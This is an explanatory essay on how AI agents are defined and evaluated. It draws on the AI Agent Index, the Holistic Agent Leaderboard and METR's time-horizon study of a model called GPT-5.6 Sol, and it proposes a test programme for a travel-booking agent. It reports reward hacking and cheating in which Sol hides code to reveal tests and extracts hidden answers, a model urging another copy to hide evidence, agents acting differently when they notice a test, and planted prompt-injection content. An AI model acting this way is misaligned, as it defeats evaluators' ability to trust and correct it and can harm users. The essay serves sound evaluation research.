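| Makes context-specific plans | Anything that can plan, perhaps even the itinerary chatbot | The situation the agent plans for | A plan that fits the new situation | Harm from programs with fixed steps |
| A model determines the steps | Agents built on language models | The model, tools and instructions | An acceptable sequence of steps | Fixed programs and classical planners |
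| Would adapt if its actions had other effects | Anything that adapts | What each action does | Behaviour that changes to suit | How much damage it can do |
| The user's role | Any agent with a user | How much the user takes part | Asking the user at the right moments | Harm to people other than the user |

All four teams could announce that they had tested an agent's safety, and their results would barely overlap.

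### From five dimensions to a list of measures

Lassiter and Bent built their compendium, a survey with a companion website, to make tests easier to compare. They sorted existing measures and benchmarks under Bent's five dimensions.

| Dimension | Some of what it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Navigation, tool use, consistency, robustness | AgentDojo, for resistance to injected instructions |
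| Learning and adaptation | Cost, planning, reliability, generality | How closely the agent's steps match a reference plan |
| Autonomy | Levels of autonomy, safety | How often a person has to step in |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Goal complexity, carrying out tasks, recovery | The share of multi-step tasks in which the agent recovers from early errors |
| Temporal coherence | Consistent memory, context and intent | How far the system's internal state has moved from a reference state |

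One useful measure looks at an agent's worst result. The tester runs each of N tasks under M altered conditions and records s as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

average success = (1 ÷ NM) × Σᵢ Σₘ sᵢ,ₘ

worst-case success = (1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ minₘ sᵢ,ₘ

If an agent books ten trips under each of five conditions, and every trip fails under exactly one condition, its average success is 80%. Its worst-case success, the share of trips that succeed under all five conditions, is zero. Worst-case success suits the planning definition because it shows whether the agent can handle every version of a task. Adding conditions can lower this score but never raise it, so it's only fair to compare agents tested under the same conditions.

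Plan adherence suits the definition badly. It compares the agent's steps, a, with the steps of a reference plan, p:

plan adherence = (1 ÷ min(T, L)) × the number of positions j at which aⱼ = pⱼ

T is the number of steps the agent took, L is the number of steps in the reference plan, and the count stops at the smaller of the two. Suppose the reference plan for the Lisbon trip is to check the calendar, search flights, search hotels, pay for the flight and pay for the hotel. The agent finds no suitable Thursday flight, so it searches flights again, then follows the remaining steps in order. The extra search moves each later step back by one place, so only the first two steps match and the agent scores 40%. An agent that checked the calendar, searched flights once and gave up would score 100%. A tester who used this measure would penalise the agent for adapting its plan to the situation, as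 the planning definition requires.

Lassiter and Bent acknowledge several gaps in the methods they collected. Navigation tests mostly use measures that don't transfer from one type of model to another, and one scale ranks agents by how many kinds of task they have "mastered" without defining mastery. They also want better tests of memory and of an agent's awareness of its current state.

Temporal coherence has the least coverage. Its measures come almost entirely from one 2026 source, and they require access to a system's internal state, which outside testers of a commercial model usually don't have. For agents' resistance to attacks, the compendium lists a benchmark that actually tests detectors of fake audio. It also prints the faulty formula for outcome consistency that Rabanser and colleagues later corrected. Most of its safety measures count broken rules, so they can't detect harmful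 side effects that no rule prohibits.

### Which agents qualify for the Index

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, had to turn a definition into a list of products. They didn't propose a new one. They took four properties from earlier work and set a practical threshold for each:

- autonomy: the user and the agent at least share the planning and the work
- goal complexity: the agent can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, starting from a high-level request
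- environmental interaction: it can change things on a computer and choose its tools
- generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks

A product had to meet all four criteria. It also had to show some sign of importance, such as a developer worth at least a billion dollars, and be general-purpose and usable by the public without engineering skills. Of 95 candidates, 30 qualified as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

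A definition can change a lot when it is turned into a test. Staufer and colleagues describe goal complexity as including long-term planning and breaking goals into subgoals. The threshold for it is three tool calls, which are much easier to check. But an agent could make three calls with hardly any planning, by searching for flights, searching again and booking the first result.

The practical requirements matter at least as much. They exclude agents that can only write code, although Claude Code qualifies because people can use it for other work. They also exclude systems that companies use only internally, so an index of public products could not have covered the internal research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that internal systems are much harder to learn about.

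For each product, the researchers looked for 45 pieces of public information, eight of them about safety. Across the 30 products, they found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Developers of 25 products had published no results from their own safety tests, and 23 products had no public information about testing by outsiders. The business platforms had the most gaps, with about two-thirds of their safety entries empty. Claude Code was the only product with information for all eight safety items.

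Only four products had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. (The figure is two in one of the case studies, apparently by mistake.) This is a serious gap if the scaffold and tools determine much of what an agent can do, because a buyer can't learn from a report on the model whether the finished product asks for approval before it pays for something.

A developer may have tested its agent even if its entry in the Index is empty. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests themselves. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies responded in substance. So the Index measures disclosure, and a careful company that publishes nothing looks the same as a careless one. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found that developers said much more about what their agents could do than about safety.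 The two editions used different criteria, so comparing their totals wouldn't show whether disclosure has improved.

### Testing many agents in the same way

Even testers who agree on what to include can get results that aren't comparable if one team's software retries failed calls and another's doesn't. In 2024, *AI Agents That Matter* criticised agent tests for measuring only accuracy and ignoring cost. Several of the same researchers then built a common system for running the tests, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025).

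Kapoor and colleagues' software separates the agent from the benchmark. A developer supplies a function that takes a task and returns an answer, and the software sets up an isolated machine, runs the agent, records every call to the model, scores the result and adds up the cost. It can run hundreds of machines at once, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. Kapoor and colleagues used it for 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000.

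Which agent looks best can depend on whether cost is counted. On one science benchmark, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% for about a fifth of the price. On a web benchmark, two combinations of model and scaffold scored within two percentage points of each other, but one cost $171 to test and the other $1,577. The most expensive run offered the best accuracy for its price on only one of the nine benchmarks. These models are now old and prices change quickly, so the method of comparing accuracy and cost together matters more than these rankings.

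Kapoor and colleagues also report that more reasoning left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. (In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that it reduced accuracy in most.) They could afford only one run for most combinations, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A single run also can't show whether an agent would succeed again, which pass^k is meant to measure.

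### What the logs revealed

A score shows whether the agent passed but not how. To find out how, Kapoor and colleagues had a language model search the logs for particular kinds of behaviour, then checked three samples by hand. Between 87% and 100% of the model's flags in each sample were correct. They didn't measure how many cases it missed.

On a benchmark where agents have to reproduce the results of scientific papers, some agents guessed the answers or typed plausible numbers into the code. On a web benchmark, agents came across the test's answers online in eight cases. In at least two of these, the agent noticed the answer and continued without using it, so not all eight cases count as cheating.

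Other logs showed that the test was at fault. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into a barrier such as a crashed browser or a missing file. One benchmark required agents to leave the answer blank if they couldn't find the information, while the scaffold required them to write an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents explained why they were abstaining, and the scoring software counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

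The most worrying examples came from τ-bench's airline tasks. One agent charged a customer with a $1,000 budget $2,010, using the wrong payment method. Another paid with the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the payment. The bookings were simulated, and the runs can't show how often such errors happen because the scaffold's example conversations included real test questions. Kapoor and colleagues found this leak only by reading the logs, after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and discarded the scores. Still, the agents did make these errors, even though they had been given some of the test questions.

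Pass-or-fail scoring gives very different failures the same score. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

Lassiter and Bent object that the leaderboard's benchmarks measure particular skills, such as competitive programming, rather than the parts of their five dimensions. They are right, but a company choosing an agent to fix bugs may care more about that skill than about temporal coherence. Under the planning definition, a different weakness is that these benchmarks rarely test an agent on the same task with and without a surprise, so a high score doesn't show whether the agent adapted or just met familiar conditions.

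### Three time horizons for one model

Logs can show that an agent passed a test in a way the tester didn't intend, but the tester still has to decide how to score that pass. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

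METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | What the count assumes |
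|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | Sol couldn't have done the task properly |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | The remaining tasks are a fair sample |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Cheating takes as much ability as doing the task |

The last column is an interpretation, and all of its assumptions could be wrong. Excluding the runs with cheating also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models.

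The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change the measured time horizon. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves four properly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester excludes those tasks and 80% if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon is therefore below 20 hours under the first rule and above 20 hours under the other two.

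OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential information, and that the review didn't change METR's conclusions. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Good planning, bad alignment or a broken test?

Under the planning definition, finding an exploit can be good planning, because the agent has worked out a course of action for its situation and the definition doesn't limit how a plan reaches its goal. Testers who want to know what an agent could do if it ignored the rules should count the exploit as evidence of ability.

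A time horizon measures how long a task an agent can complete, based on the time the task takes a person. If a task takes a person 20 hours but anyone who knew about a bug could pass it in ten minutes, an agent's passing through the bug is no evidence that it can do 20 hours of work. The result is invalid as a measure of task length, though it may still show something about the agent's planning.

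Whether an unintended strategy shows a failure of alignment depends on what the agent had reason to think it was allowed to do. If a tester expects the Lisbon agent to book a flight and it finds a cheaper overnight train, the route is unintended but acceptable. If the agent uses a discount code meant for airline staff, the user probably wouldn't approve, even if she never mentioned discount codes. If the instructions forbid such codes, the agent has disobeyed. METR's definition covers both bugs and forbidden strategies, so its cheating rate doesn't measure disobedience alone. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats.

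Concealment is stronger evidence of a problem, because it's hard to explain as a misunderstanding. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

A tester could separate these explanations by running three versions of each task:

- the tester fixes the bug, and the results show whether the agent can do the work
- the bug stays and the instructions forbid using it, and the results show whether the agent obeys
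- the bug stays and the instructions don't mention it, and the results show what the agent does when left to judge for itself

An agent that succeeds in the first version and cheats in the third can plan well and tends to take shortcuts, so reporting both takes more than one number.

Later models that cheat less won't necessarily be safer. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model showed far fewer problems, METR would worry that it had learned to hide them. This concern is reasonable, but it means that either more or less cheating could be a bad sign. To tell whether a model cheats less or just hides it better, testers would need evidence from inside the company, such as how it trained the model.

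### A test programme for the Lisbon agent

A tester who starts from the planning definition wants to know whether an agent can make suitable plans in an uncertain situation. One way to test this is with copies of airline and hotel sites, a payment system, a calendar and a mailbox, all cut off from the internet. The user's account already contains other bookings. The test covers 20 trips, including the Lisbon trip, with different dates, budgets and cities.

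| Test | Example | What it measures | What a completion score would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the task | The same trip 20 times | How much results vary | Whether failures are spread out or always hit the same trips |
| Change something midway | The fare rises from 210 to 340 euros after the search | Whether the agent revises the rest of its plan | A deposit it paid on a hotel it then dropped |
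| Withhold information | The calendar doesn't give the meeting's time zone | Whether it looks for the fact or asks | A lucky guess |
| Add an unlisted outcome | The airline takes payment but issues a voucher instead of a ticket | Whether it notices that its plan doesn't cover this | The value of stopping safely |
| Plant untrusted content | One hotel review contains instructions and another is false | Whether strangers can redirect or mislead it | Passport details sent to a stranger during a successful trip |
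| Record side effects | A log of every change, in all the other tests | What else the agent did | Another trip cancelled to free up money |

The programme should also include a simple script that always books the first available flight and hotel. If the script does as well as the agent on a test, passing that test doesn't require a context-specific plan. The script might handle ordinary trips quite well but fail when the fare rises, in which case the difference between its score and the agent's would be some evidence of planning.

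For the midway test, the tester needs to know the best possible result. If the hotel price jumps after the agent has paid for a non-refundable flight, there may be no way to stay under 600 euros, and the right response is to ask the user. The tester should also include a few trips that are impossible from the start. The attacks by OpenAI's and AISI's agents began with tasks that the agents couldn't complete, or treated as impossible, so a tester who uses only solvable tasks will miss what happens when an agent gets stuck.

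Withheld information needs similar care. If the meeting is always on Lisbon time, an agent that assumes Lisbon time without checking will always be right, so the tester should make it Berlin time on half of the trips. On some trips, an old email should contain the answer, and on others only the user should know it, because an agent that asks the user about everything, even what it could look up, isn't much use either.

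The planted content should also include some instructions the agent has to follow, so that it can't get full marks by ignoring everything it reads.

Comparing the user's accounts before and after a trip doesn't reveal every side effect. If an agent holds five refundable seats and releases four, the final bookings don't show the four it released. The tester also has to record each call the agent makes and check how it affects other people.

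Suppose an agent is asked to book 100 trips and gets the right flights and hotel for 90 of them. On eight of those 90, it also cancels another booking, and on another three of those, it sends passport details to a stranger. On six of the remaining ten trips, it stops to ask a sensible question, and on four it books the wrong day. Its completion score is 90%, but the user would be happy with only 79 of the trips. She would also much prefer the six trips where the agent stopped to ask a question to the 11 completed trips where it did damage.

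Each of the first five tests uses 20 trips and runs each trip 20 times, for a total of 2,000 runs. A run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard costs about $1.84 on average, so at that rate the tests would cost roughly $3,700. The real cost would depend on the model and the length of the task, but a company that sells AI travel agents could afford to run the tests before each release. Building realistic copies of the websites would probably cost more than running the agent.

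### What the tests can't establish

Suppose the agent leaks no personal details in any of the 2,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the tester could be 95% confident that the true leak rate was below about 0.15%, which would still allow up to about 1,500 leaks in a million trips. But the runs aren't independent, since there are only 20 different trips. If the agent always behaves the same way on a given trip, the tester has only 20 independent results, and the leak rate could be as high as 14% at the same confidence level.

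Testing more trips would narrow this range, but only for trips like the ones in the test. Nobody can draw a fair sample of situations that nobody has thought of. Once the tester writes down the airline voucher, it can remain an unlisted outcome only for the agent and its developer. Keeping it secret from them makes the test more informative about how the agent handles surprises, but doesn't show what the agent would do in a situation that would also surprise the tester.

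Two agents could behave identically on every test in a finite set and differently elsewhere, even if neither paid attention to being tested. Some agents do pay attention to it. METR saw Sol reason at length about its test environment, and an agent that recognises a copy of an airline's website might behave better there than on the real one.

Tests can still prove that an agent meets the planning definition. The definition covers any system capable of planning, so a few good plans in unfamiliar situations are enough. Failures can't prove that an agent doesn't qualify, because a better scaffold might bring out the ability, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Safety tests, by contrast, are conclusive only when the agent fails. One leaked passport proves that an agent can leak passports, which no number of clean runs can rule out.

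A limit outside the agent can provide some of the assurance that tests can't. If the payment system caps spending at 600 euros, the cap applies during strikes, on strange websites and in situations nobody imagined, as long as the payment software works and the agent has no other way to pay. Testers can check that software much more thoroughly than they can check the agent, because the software only enforces one simple rule. But a spending limit won't stop the agent from cancelling another trip, and someone has to think of that risk before they can set a limit for it.
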